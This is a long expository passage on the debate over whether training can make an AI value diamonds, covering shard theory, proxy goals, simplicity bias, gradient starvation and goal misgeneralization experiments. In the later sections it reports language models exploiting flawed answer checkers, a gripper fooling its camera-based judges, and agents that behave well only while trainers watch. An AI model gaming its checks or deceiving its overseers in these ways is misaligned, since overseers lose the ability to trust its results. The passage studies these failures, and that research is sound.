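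Turner replied that he had never claimed to solve the original problem. He thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which posed it, made a serious mistake in choosing it as a step towards alignment. He thinks an agent devoted to one quantity is unnatural, and that assuming unlimited computing power is a trap because it leads researchers to imagine an agent that scores every possible plan and carries out the one with the highest score. Such an agent would choose any disastrous plan that the scoring rule overrated by enough. Turner considers this design basically impossible to align compared with an agent made of shards, so he doesn't expect work on it to help with the agents people will build.

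Turner may be right that a perfect maximizer is a poor model of a trained agent, but Soares's point about knowledge doesn't depend on that model. A laboratory could produce one diamond-loving AI without knowing how to give the next AI a different value or which changes to the training recipe would make it fail, and a predictive guarantee requires that knowledge.

### The computer-vision analogy

Turner answered the complaint about missing insight with an example from computer vision. Experts used to hand-design the features that a program should look for in a picture. Someone who told them to use deep learning instead could not have said which features the network would learn, or how it would work inside. The advice was still good, because the trained networks outperformed the hand-designed programs. Turner thinks that a plan which gives specific reasons to expect an AI to make real diamonds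 would be progress in the same way. He added that he was not offering an impressive new alignment technique but "proposing that we don't need one."

The example shows that people can have a method that works before they understand why it works. It gives less support for trusting a method in advance. Engineers could test a vision network on thousands of labelled pictures it had never seen, and a mistake did little harm. If the network labelled the pictures correctly, it usually didn't matter which cues it had used, and as Hubinger's cat-picture example showed, those cues often differ from the ones people use. The trainers of the diamond AI need it to follow the right cue, but an agent that follows a proxy can pass the same tests. The final test of its values comes when it has taken over the world, and the trainers cannot repeat that test.

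One commenter on Soares's critique proposed building a record of tests by training a million AIs instead of one, each with different reward functions, and studying how close each came to truly valuing diamonds. The trainers would use the results to plan another batch, and might also try bananas and chairs as targets. Such results could support a claim about a whole range of designs. But the commenter noted that the AIs that seem better may only be better liars, so the plan depends on reliable tools for looking inside the networks.

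### Multiplying the steps

Two people can agree about every step of the diamond story and still disagree about the whole. To see how, condense its premises into five steps: the concept of diamond forms, the early rewards attach to it, the agent comes to want more diamonds to exist, this desire remains the strongest through the harder tasks, and it survives reflection and the handshake. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of success if all the earlier ones have succeeded. These numbers are invented. The chance that all five succeed is

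0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The story would then fail about two times in three, although every step in it is likely.

With nine steps at 80% each, the figure drops to 13%. But dividing the same events into smaller pieces cannot make them less likely. If the nine steps describe the same story as the five, they must average about 88% each. The forum entry *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that people tend to give middling probabilities to whatever steps they are shown, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough steps.

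The entry's main example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance that he would pass the remaining two, while prediction markets implied 75%. The entry suggests that Silver had not imagined how differently he would see Trump after four successes. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who advises against this style of reasoning altogether. Multiplying the probabilities is valid, however, if each one takes the earlier successes into account.

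The same mistake is easy to make with the diamond story. Suppose there is an even chance that values form as robustly as Turner hopes. If they do, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and if they don't, each succeeds 62% of the time. Any one step considered by itself still has an 80% chance, but the chance that all five succeed is now about 50%, because an early success is evidence that values form robustly. After four successes, the fifth step has a 93% chance.

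Alternative routes raise the figure too. Suppose each of the five steps can happen in two independent ways, and each way has an 80% chance. Each step then has a 96% chance of happening, and the whole story has an 82% chance. Turner's story contains some alternatives of this kind. The network may form a humanlike concept of diamond because that concept reflects how the world is structured, or because the network learned from human data. Later, the agent works to preserve its concern for diamonds, and Turner suggests that trainers who trust it by then could tell it about any danger it has missed.

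Having alternative designs makes it more likely that some run would work. If three independent designs each have a 33% chance, there is a 70% chance that at least one would work. But trainers who can't tell which designs would work and have only one attempt still have a 33% chance of picking a good one. They would do better only if they could recognise a failing run in time and switch.

Listing many routes to an outcome can also easily make it seem more likely than it is. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, the forum writer TFD points out that slight overestimates of each route's probability add up. Five mutually exclusive routes that each have a 5% chance total 25%, but anyone who rates each at 10% will arrive at 50%. Routes that seem separate may also depend on the same step.

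Turner sees many ways for the story to end well because he accepts many outcomes as success and expects the agent to help keep its own values on course. Steiner multiplies in another probability for every choice the trainers don't understand, lowering the overall chance of success. Soares doesn't count most of Turner's good endings, because he is asking for an AI that definitely optimises diamonds. He also expects reflection to undo the plan however the diamond shard was formed. If every route leads through the same handshake, and diamonds survive it only one time in ten, adding routes can't raise the chance of success above 10%. Turner thinks a strong diamond shard will probably survive the handshake, in which case it helps to have more ways of forming one.

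## Which of several rewarded features the agent learns to value

The diamond story needs its third premise, that the early rewards connect approaching mainly to the diamond concept and only weakly to proxies. One objection to this premise runs as follows:

1. A reward strengthens every computation that made the rewarded action more likely.
2. Many features are present whenever the trainers reward the robot at a diamond. The stone is also shiny and small, for example, and the trainers approve.
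3. Training data cannot separate features that never come apart in it.
4. The story therefore leaves open which of these features the agent will value.

In the simple robot with one parameter for each feature, the data cannot separate two features that are equally active in every scene. When the robot approaches something and receives a reward R, each feature's parameter changes by α · R · (1 − p) · x, where p is the probability with which the robot approached and x is how active the feature was. The two features therefore get the same update every time, and if their parameters start out equal, they stay equal however long the training lasts.

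The network's inductive bias still favours some features over others, so the outcome is not random. But the rewards alone cannot determine which feature the agent learns to value, so the training story needs one of Hubinger's nudges, a reason to expect the agent to value diamonds rather than another feature rewarded along with them.

Soares wrote that unless the trainers are very careful, the agent ends up with goals about things that go along with diamonds, such as glittering things, stones cut in a stylised way, and being near diamonds rather than diamonds existing. Turner questioned the "rather than", asking why the agent wouldn't have these goals in addition to the intended one.

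Soares also objected to the harder tasks meant to teach the agent to think. Rewarding these tasks strengthens goals that help with thinking but have nothing to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner relied on the diamond at the end of every task to keep the diamond shard stronger than the others. But the agent also finishes a task whenever it reaches the diamond, so "get to the diamond" and "finish the task" earn exactly the same rewards unless the trainers add tasks that end without a diamond or a reward.

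### Six contrast scenes

Turner wants the trainers to separate the features by varying what is in front of the robot, and he lists six example scenes. The table classifies these scenes by five candidate features.

| Scene | Reward for approaching | Gem | Shiny | Looks like a diamond to the trainer | What trainers reward | Diamond within sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Positive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
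| Sapphire | Negative | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nothing | None | No | No | No | No | No |
| Five chairs | Negative | No | No | No | No | No |
| White shiny object | Negative | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Small object | Negative | No | No | No | No | No |

A robot that goes to gems loses reward at the sapphire, and one that goes to shiny things loses it at the white object as well. One that goes to any object also loses reward at the chairs. But the features in the last three columns match the rewards in every row, so the rewards in these scenes don't favor any one of the three over the others.

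The training scenes rule out only some of the values in Soares's examples. The scene with the white shiny object rules out a love of glitter. The scene with the sapphire rules out a love of cut stones, but only if the sapphire is cut. No scene counts against wanting to be near diamonds, because the trainers reward the agent for being near them.

Rules that combine features can also earn full reward. Suppose the robot notices only whether an object is a gem, whether it is shiny, whether it is small and whether it is white. These four features have 16 combinations, and the five scenes that contain an object cover at most five of them. Training leaves at least 11 combinations untested, so at least 2,048 (2^11) different rules earn full reward. Most are bizarre, but "approach white gems" is not, and it would lead the robot to a white topaz.

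The trainers can add scenes in which some of the remaining features no longer predict reward. They could penalise the robot for approaching convincing fakes, which would separate real diamonds from stones that only look real. They could also offer it a choice between one diamond on a table and two in a sealed vault, where it will never see them, and reward it for choosing the vault. That would count against wanting diamonds within sight.

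"What trainers reward" is different because trainers can't design a scene that separates it from the target. An agent with this value will approve of whatever they decide to reward. It would behave well while the trainers were present and judged the stones correctly, but it would have no reason to make diamonds once they were gone. Mistaken rewards would give this agent an advantage in training over one that wanted diamonds.

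### Concepts the agent already has

Turner's main reply is that the robot starts out more likely to learn to value some features than others. It has already learned to represent diamonds, and he expects few of its other active concepts to give a simple rule that sorts the scenes correctly. He also expects the update to favour concepts that are strongly active when the reward arrives.

Suppose the simple robot's diamond concept has an activity of 1 when a diamond is in front of it, while its concept of "looks like a diamond to the trainer" has an activity of only 0.2. Each rewarded approach then raises the diamond concept's parameter five times as much as the other concept's. A concept's push towards approaching is its parameter multiplied by its activity, so the diamond concept soon contributes 25 times as much as the other, or 96% of their combined push. The robot ends up steering mostly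 by diamonds, even though both concepts fit the rewards equally well.

The same arithmetic favours shininess if the robot represents shininess more strongly, at least until the contrast scenes correct it. Charles Foster's suggestion of placing a label under the diamond has a similar weakness. The label may make the diamond concept more active, but the robot might learn to approach labelled objects unless the trainers also put labels under the sapphire and the chairs.

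Turner also suggests that the trainers look inside the network to find out which features a diamond activates. They could then change the scenes until only the diamond feature distinguishes those where the robot should approach from those where it should stay away. This would deal with proxies that the trainers would never have thought of. But they would have to identify the diamond feature correctly, and a feature that responds to pictures of diamonds might stand for "diamond in a photograph" or "expensive stone". The trainers can test their guess by showing the network thousands of fakes, rough stones and hidden diamonds. Because they give no rewards during these tests, a wrong guess wastes some time but does not shape the robot's values.

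If the robot still learns to value some proxies, Turner accepts them as extra shards, provided the diamond shard is strong. A critic therefore has to show both that the robot will learn to like shiny things and that this liking would crowd out its concern for diamonds, or ruin the outcome even if that concern survived.

In the comments, TurnTrout asked why an agent that already had a concept of diamond, and had never seen its trainers assigning rewards, would learn to follow the trainers' labelling. Wentworth replied that a concept of diamond is not yet a concept of approaching or producing one. To represent approaching a diamond, the agent also needs some concept of itself, or at least of the body it controls, so it has to build the goal out of smaller concepts. On this view, which goal it learns depends on how short each candidate is in its internal language, and none of the candidates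 is a single concept.

The agent's vocabulary of concepts could matter a great deal. Suppose the agent has 1,024 concepts, so naming one takes 10 bits, and training favours a goal half as much for each extra bit needed to describe it. Then each extra concept in a goal's description makes training favour that goal about a thousand times less.

- "Approach diamond" and "approach gem" both use two concepts. Length does not separate them, and the sapphire has to do the work.
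- "Approach what trainer believes diamond" needs at least four concepts, so it is about a million times less favoured than "approach diamond". This supports Turner.
- "Make more diamond exist" is longer than "approach diamond". If the rewards fit both, the agent learns to want diamonds nearby, which supports Wentworth and Soares.

Description lengths depend on what the agent learned earlier. A robot that knew nothing about training would need many concepts to describe the trainers' rewards, but a language model has read a great deal about reward, as Turner now grants, and may have a short expression for "what gets a good score". No one has measured such a vocabulary in an agent like Turner's, and real training may not follow description length closely. Researchers have, however, tested which of several useful features a network learns.

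### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, gave networks several features that each predicted the right answer perfectly but differed in complexity. They defined a feature's complexity as the fewest straight pieces needed to form a boundary between the two classes. With the simplest feature, all the positive examples lie on one side of a line, while with more complex ones, positive and negative examples alternate in five or seven bands.

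Shah and colleagues tested which features the trained networks relied on by shuffling a feature's values among the examples, so that it no longer predicted the answer. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' performance to chance. Shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and one simple feature. The networks had ignored the complex features, although networks trained without the simple feature learned them well.

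The same pattern appeared with pictures. Each of the 50,000 training pictures had a handwritten digit above a photograph: a zero with a car, or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify the pictures by the digit alone, and swapping the photographs did not affect their performance. One of the four could classify the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when the photographs were the only cue.

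Another experiment by Shah and colleagues poses a bigger problem for Turner's contrast scenes. They added noise to the simple feature so that it predicted the right answer only 95% of the time, while the complex features remained perfect predictors. The networks still used only the simple feature, and so got about 5% of new examples wrong. A robot with this bias might keep going to shiny things even though it was punished for doing so in a few trials. Two common remedies for fragile networks, training groups of them and training on deliberately altered examples, did not remove the bias.

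Simplicity bias does not always favour the proxy. For a network that learns from raw pixels, brightness is probably a simpler feature to learn than diamond. But if the network already has a well-developed diamond concept from pre-training, using that concept may be no harder than using brightness. Turner's plan depends on this effect of pre-training, which the experiment with artificial bands did not test.

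It is also hard to tell in advance which of two everyday features is simpler. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier studies relied on partly artificial data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Their paper, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gave one for networks with a single hidden layer. Nobody has a comparable measure for "diamond" and "shiny" in a large pre-trained network, and without it trainers cannot use simplicity bias to predict what the robot will value.

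### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation helps to explain why a network can stop at the first feature that works. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which the most frequent features leave too little training signal for rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, later gave a formal account. They write sᵢ for the strength of feature i in the training data and zⱼ* for how strongly the network responds to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

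dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0,

that is, if making feature i stronger leaves the network responding less to feature j.

In the simplest demonstration by Pezeshki and colleagues, a network with 500 hidden units sorts points on a plane into two classes. At first, no straight line separated the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then moved the points slightly, so that a line could barely separate them by horizontal position, and the network ignored vertical position almost entirely. Neither longer training nor several standard adjustments to the training method helped.

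They also proved that the stronger of two features will starve the weaker one if the network is so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model, the task has two classes, and the learning of the two features is linked. The proof concerns networks that learn from labelled examples, but the simple robot shows a similar effect with rewards. Its updates contain the factor 1 − p, where p is its probability of approaching diamonds. When it approaches them half the time, a reward of 1 moves a fully active feature's parameter by 0.5. Once it approaches them 95% of the time, the same reward moves the parameter by only 0.05, so a feature that becomes active late in training receives only small updates.

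Turner relies on this effect to protect the diamond concept, but starvation protects whichever feature the robot learns first. If the robot first learns to follow shininess, and shininess earns nearly all the available reward, the diamond concept starves instead. The contrast scenes therefore need to come before the robot settles on a rule, or reduce a shine-seeking robot's reward enough to restart its learning.

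Pezeshki and colleagues also proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling. It penalises very large outputs instead of large parameters, so that the stronger feature stops growing and the weaker one can catch up. For Turner, this might help the diamond concept catch up with shininess early on, but if the trainers kept using it, it might also let a replacement for the diamond concept catch up later.

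### Agents that differ only by chance

Even if trainers keep every training choice the same, two runs may produce different results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by repeating an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who had trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent usually went to the gem, as though it had learned to value colour rather than shape.

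Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the original result was weaker than it looked, because the agent saw a shrunken version of the maze, and the shrinking made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw, which cut training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, and trained over 1,000 agents. In each main set-up they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and its training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes.

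Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went to the green line, while others still went to the yellow gem. Nearly all navigated the maze as well as before.

The explanation is that each image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking at the red grid, the green grid or both. An agent that happened to rely on green would go to a green line, and one that happened to rely on red would go to the yellow gem. In a version with plain black backgrounds, agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one. This choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

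People had asked whether the agents cared about colour or shape, but much of the answer turned out to be a feature the question left out. Steiner had worried about unlisted options like this. The channel explanation is also incomplete. Agents trained on a red line against a black background could see the line in only one grid, so they should all have learned the same thing, yet they split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain the split.

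They also trained 512 agents to find a white line and looked for unusual ones. One strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, a laboratory that trains 100 has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. A hundred good results would therefore not rule out a rare bad one, and trainers who plan to build a single powerful AI get only one result.

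Turner could reply that these small networks began with random parameters and no concept of a line or a gem. A network that already had a strong diamond concept might learn to value diamonds whatever the random seed. The experiment is not evidence against this, but it does show that trainers should check it with many seeds.

### How often the proxy has to fail

A contrast scene can help only if it comes up often enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) turned this into a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call each possible training environment a level. A level distinguishes the proxy from the true goal if some policy that is best for the proxy there falls clearly short of the true goal. It does not distinguish them if every policy that is best for the proxy there is also best for the true goal.

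Their theorem on ordinary training concerns a method that stops at any policy whose average reward is within some tolerance ε of the best possible. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and distinguishing levels make up a share d of training. A policy that always follows the proxy loses reward only in those levels, so it loses at most d on average. If d is no larger than ε, training may stop at this policy. For example, this can happen when distinguishing levels make up 1% of training and the tolerance is 2%. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. It doesn't account for the network's inductive biases, which may make the outcome likely or unlikely.

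Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend training on regret instead. An agent's regret in a level is the reward the best policy would have earned there minus the agent's own reward. An adversary keeps choosing the levels with the greatest regret for the agent to train on. If the agent ignores the true goal, the adversary finds levels where this loses reward and gives the agent more of them.

In the ideal case, this gives a guarantee about deployment. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy does as well as possible in every level and so has no regret. An agent within ε of this ideal has regret of at most ε even in its worst level, so in deployment it falls at most ε short of the best possible performance on average, whatever mixture of those levels it meets.

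They tested both methods in three small grid worlds. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy. In another, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and may learn to collect more keys than it needs. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, mice in the corner and key worlds learned to pursue the proxy unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the goal, while 1% was enough in the dish world.

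The regret-based methods worked with much rarer distinguishing levels. In the corner world, all of them worked when 1% of training levels were distinguishing. The best one worked in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible reward, which trainers will seldom have. With a more realistic estimate, it did worse than ordinary training in the key world. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if the adversary could create them by editing other levels.

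If Turner's trainers use their six scenes equally often, the sapphire appears in a sixth of the trials. That is more than the 10% the mice needed, though a figure from a small grid world may not hold for a robot. Rarer contrasts are a bigger problem because Turner imagined as few as 50 trials, and a kind of scene that makes up 1% of trials has a 61% chance of never appearing in 50.

The guarantee also assumes that the trainers give the correct reward in distinguishing levels. It can therefore help against gems, shininess and fakes that the trainers recognise, but not against "what trainers reward". The adversary calculates regret from the trainers' rewards, so it will never find a level in which this proxy does badly.

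### What earlier training leaves behind

Turner's trainers start with a robot that has already had some training, and they go on to train it on many further tasks. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how this kind of training history affects what an agent pursues. They trained 298 agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, some with one goal throughout and others with one goal followed by another. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 pairings, with 100 trials of each.

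The agents chose between objects fairly consistently. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, and the scores predicted held-out choices with 90% accuracy among pairs where the agent had a clear preference. Training had not required this consistency, since each agent only ever had one goal object to find at a time.

Shape mattered more than colour in most cases, the reverse of what the yellow-gem experiment had suggested. Some features were also much easier to learn than others. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, while an agent trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red things. In both cases the rewards didn't distinguish colour from shape, and the agent pursued whichever was easier to learn.

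Brown and Young built a small model of this process. It represents an object as a list of features and keeps a table M of how strongly learning about one feature affects another. If an agent with no preferences trains on a goal g until it reliably pursues it, the value it gives to another object o, as a fraction of the value it gives to g, is

(o · M · g) / (g · M · g).

For a red cross, the fitted table gives 4.5 for red with itself, 8.9 for cross with itself and −0.4 for the effect of each on the other. The −0.4 counts twice, once in each direction, so the total is 12.6. Crosses in general receive a value of (8.9 − 0.4)/12.6, or 0.67, and red things receive 0.33. For a red diamond shape, the same calculation gives 0.56 to red and 0.44 to the shape.

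The model also shows how an early value can block a later one. Suppose the agent trains on the red diamond shape and then on the red cross. It already likes red things, so it is partly attracted to the red cross from the start and has less to learn. By the end, it values crosses at 0.25 instead of 0.67, while it still values the diamond shape almost as much as before. Brown and Young observed both effects in their agents and connect the blocking with gradient starvation.

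This gives Turner some support. A value that forms early can last through training on something else, and it can stop competing values from forming. An early mistake can last too. If the robot first learns to like shiny things, later rewards at diamonds will partly strengthen that liking and leave less to be learned about diamonds.

Brown and Young's model predicted which object an agent would prefer in 88% of the clear cases, using only the agent's training history. The figure was 79% when they excluded the times an agent reached neither object. A version that used only the most recent goal scored 77% on the first measure, so earlier training matters. But a version that left out the order of the goals did almost as well as the full model, at 87%. Order affected preferences for some pairs of goals but explained little of the overall variation. This gives less support to a plan that depends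 on forming the diamond shard first.

The agents were small image networks with no pre-training, and Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history. Their model also requires as inputs the relevant features and how easily the network learns each one, which they estimated from many agents trained in the same mazes. Turner's trainers would need similar estimates for diamonds, gems, shininess and approval before they trained the robot whose values they wanted to predict.

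### The same training in different models

Large pre-trained models can also draw different lessons from the same examples. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI compared language models that learn to cheat at programming tasks, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the program that checks their answers. The group trained models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families on the same 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds.

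When the prompt asked the models to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Both models had learned how to cheat about equally well, but GPT-OSS had become much more inclined than Qwen to do it unasked.

The models were trained to copy examples, not to earn rewards, and a tendency to cheat is not the same as a value. The two models also differ in size and in what they had learned beforehand, so the comparison cannot identify the cause. But the result makes it harder to assume that pre-training will lead different networks to interpret what their trainers show them in the same way. EleutherAI suspects that the difference also explains an earlier failure. When it rewarded Qwen models for cheating, they learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless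 the prompt told them to look for exploits.

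## Reward errors, and whether many imperfect values are good enough

Contrast scenes can separate diamonds from other features only if the trainers reward the right approaches. Turner's trainers watch the robot and judge each time whether it has gone to a diamond, and they will sometimes be wrong. In the comments on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Wentworth called these errors the story's main fatal flaw, although he thought most of its pieces were basically right. Quintin Pope and Turner both replied.

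### Errors that follow a pattern

Turner originally wrote that a rule like "if diamond" would "perfectly classify" the scenes in which the robot should and shouldn't approach. Wentworth pointed out that this is true only if the trainers never make a mistake. He allowed that someone might collect diamond scenes without error, but thought it would be difficult for a large and varied collection. He considered mistakes certain when the target is human values.

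In his argument, the agent might come to act on either the concept of a diamond or a concept of how the trainers actually decide, mistakes included. Both concepts fit the rewards when the trainers judge correctly, but only the second fits when they judge wrongly. The diamond concept fits a reward that the other doesn't only rarely and by chance. Training therefore strengthens the concept of the trainers' decisions more than the concept of a diamond.

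Pope doubted that a network would arrive at such a concept, because it would have to infer a hidden cause from a series of rewards alone. People learn about the reward circuitry in their own brains from neuroscience, not by inferring it from rewards, and even neuroscientists don't usually devote their lives to activating it. Pope added that when people guess at hidden causes, they usually guess wrong, as when a religion blames natural disasters on an angry god. He also said that networks readily memorise exceptions to a simple rule instead of finding a more complicated rule that covers them. A network that has memorised one fake on one table has learned little about other fakes.

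Wentworth partly accepted this and adjusted his argument. He said the agent only has to pick up a simple pattern in the trainers' mistakes, without understanding their whole decision process. In his example, from early work on training AI with human feedback, a simulated gripper learned to place itself between a ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. It could do this from habit, without understanding the people who judged it.

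Turner answered that perfect labels were not crucial to his story, and *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* now says that the diamond rule will "strongly distinguish" the scenes. In a footnote, he proposes a smooth relationship between the number of mistakes the trainers make and the strength of the resulting value. He expects a few sudden drops at the low end, where a very weak diamond shard might never connect to the agent's planning, or might not form at all.

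This fits random slips better than the mistakes Wentworth had in mind. If a trainer's hand slips 20 times, the robot may be beside something different each time, such as a wall, a chair or a window, so it ends up with many weak habits. But if 20 fakes deceive the trainer, all 20 rewards strengthen the same habit.

### Why a fake does more harm than a missed diamond

Turner asked Wentworth for a concrete case and offered two of his own, with error rates he called exaggerated. In one, the trainer rewards 99% of approaches to cut gems but only 90% of approaches to uncut ones. In the other, the trainer is grumpy for the first five minutes and presses the reward button only 95% as often as usual. Turner saw little harm in either, beyond the agent leaning somewhat towards cut gems.

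Wentworth replied that in both cases the trainer fails to reward something good, which is generally not very dangerous. He said the dangerous mistake is rewarding something bad, such as when the AI approaches a convincing fake.

For example, suppose the simple robot has one parameter for the feature "diamond" and another for the feature "looks like a diamond". A real cut diamond activates both features, a fake activates only the second, and a rough diamond that resembles a pebble activates only the first.

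| What happens when the robot approaches | "Diamond" | "Looks like a diamond" |
|---|---|---|
| Cut diamond, trainer gives a reward | Rises | Rises equally |
| Cut diamond, trainer forgets the reward | No change | No change |
| Fake, trainer notices and gives a penalty | No change | Falls |
| Fake, trainer gives a reward | No change | Rises |
| Rough diamond, trainer mistakes it for a pebble and gives a penalty | Falls | No change |

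Forgetting to give a reward wastes a trial but favours neither feature, while rewarding a fake diamond favours the proxy. The last row is an exception to Wentworth's general rule, because a mistake about a real diamond can also favour the proxy if the stone doesn't look like a diamond.

Trainers can weaken the proxy by penalising the fakes they recognise, but Wentworth thought the result would depend on how many they catch and how many they miss. The penalties may also teach the robot to seek both real diamonds and fakes good enough to fool people, since doing so earns every reward and avoids the penalties for poor fakes. Wentworth thought an AI could easily have a concept that covers both before training starts, because good fakes and real diamonds behave alike in much of the world. People set both in rings, for example.

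Trainers in a laboratory can avoid some reward errors because they choose which stones the robot sees. They can buy diamonds from a reliable source and test them with instruments, so they never have to judge one by eye. Trainers who want to reward helpfulness or honesty have no such instrument, so a solution that works for diamonds may not work for those values.

Turner doubted that rewarding a few fake diamonds would do much damage. The agent would also meet diamonds in many other settings, such as video games where it collects them and text adventures where it goes on quests for them. A shard for things that look like diamonds to an untrained eye would play little part in those settings, so he expected it to stay weak, partly through gradient starvation. He also said he would think about whether he could fix Wentworth's argument.

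Training on video games would weaken a proxy that depends on how a stone looks to the camera. But a diamond in a video game isn't made of carbon, so trainers who reward the agent for collecting one are deliberately rewarding something other than the target. A value such as "things people call diamonds" fits the rewards for game diamonds, real stones and undetected fakes.

### How fast an advantage grows

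How much a proxy gains from the trainers' mistakes depends on how rewards build up influence. Suppose the trainers give 1,000 rewards, 980 for approaching real diamonds and 20 for approaching undetected fakes. The proxy "looks like a diamond" fits all 1,000 rewards, and "diamond" fits 980.

If every reward adds the same amount to each feature that fits it, the proxy leads by 1,000 to 980. The agent then cares about the proxy and real diamonds almost equally, so the mistakes hardly matter. If each reward instead doubles the weight of a feature that fits it relative to one that doesn't, the 980 real diamonds leave the ratio unchanged, but the 20 fakes double it 20 times. The proxy then leads by 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one.

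Wentworth expected something like the second law, with a component's weight growing exponentially in the number of bits it predicts correctly. An ideal statistical reasoner updates hypotheses this way, multiplying each one's weight by the probability it gave to what actually happened. A hypothesis that gave the reward a probability of 1 therefore doubles its weight relative to one that gave it a probability of 1/2. Turner objected that the robot isn't predicting anything at this stage, and wanted to discuss how the policy-gradient update would change it.

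Researchers have not established either law for deep networks. Even if growth is exponential, the result depends heavily on the factor by which each fake multiplies the proxy's relative weight. With a factor of 1.1 instead of 2, the proxy ends up about 6.7 times ahead, and with a factor of 1.01, it ends up only 22% ahead.

The simple robot follows neither law. Suppose both its parameters start at zero, the step size is 1, and it is rewarded for approaching 980 real diamonds and then 20 fakes. After the real diamonds, both parameters are about 3.8 and the robot approaches a real diamond 99.95% of the time, so one more reward there would raise each parameter by only 0.0005. The robot is less likely to approach a fake, which activates one feature instead of two, so the first rewarded fake raises the proxy's parameter by 0.022, more than 40 times as much. After all 20 fakes, the proxy's parameter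 is about 4.2 and the "diamond" parameter is still 3.8. The proxy's lead of roughly 10% is larger than its lead in reward count but far smaller than a million to one.

The order matters a lot. If the same robot meets the 20 fakes first and then the 980 diamonds, the proxy finishes at about 5.3 and "diamond" at 2.3. The early fakes make the robot fairly confident about anything that looks like a diamond, so it has less to learn when the real ones arrive. Trainers with a robot like this should check the first few stones especially carefully. A deep network has many layers and learns its features during training, so its numbers could be very different.

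Turner combined the two laws, guessing that the damage from errors might grow in proportion to their share of the rewards in a given kind of situation, while a concept's influence might shrink exponentially with its distance from the concepts the agent already has. On this view, a 2% error rate causes a loss of about 2%, and a proxy that the agent can't easily represent gains almost no influence. The exponential part resembles the earlier calculation in which each extra concept made a goal about a thousand times less favoured. It protects the diamond shard against an elaborate theory of how trainers behave, but offers little protection if their mistakes follow a pattern as simple as "looks like a diamond".

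Under Wentworth's exponential law, very few shards would control the agent's behavior in each situation, and fewer would influence its final values. This is why Turner thought his particular story would probably fail under the law, even with perfect labels.

Wentworth responded that the exponential form was neither obvious nor essential to his argument. He had meant to point to several reasons why an agent rewarded for a proxy would come to care about the proxy, any one of which he thought would be enough. Training might run for a long time on very varied data. It might be so efficient that shards which don't fit the rewards exactly disappear. The proxy might be a more natural concept than the target, in a network where the strongest shard alone determines each decision. Or the shard that captures the proxy might keep a small advantage throughout training.

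Most of these conditions involve one shard displacing the others. Wentworth noticed that Turner seemed to care a lot about whether few or many shards controlled each decision, and said he still didn't see why it mattered.

### Many slightly different diamond shards

Pope had already suggested one reason. He agreed that something like Wentworth's distortion happens in training, but he expected the distorted shard to exist alongside the diamond shard rather than replace it. Both would be part of a giant ensemble of shards, each embodying a slightly different interpretation of what a diamond is. Pope thought such an agent would probably like polished, sparkling stones more than a giant slab of pure diamond, because the people who trained it think of diamonds as jewellery.

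For Turner's purposes this would be a success, since well-cut diamonds are still diamonds.

Turner's basic intuition was that the more interests are represented in a bargain, the more likely it is that some of them are the right ones. He guessed that once a shard is strong enough for the agent to endorse it on reflection, its share in the final settlement is roughly proportional to its strength, so the right shard wouldn't have to dominate. Turner also said he is risk-averse about the future, and would much rather be certain that a tenth of the reachable universe goes well than take a 20% chance of all of it going well, even though the gamble is worth twice as much on average. A large ensemble of shards appeals to someone with this preference because it makes partial success more likely.

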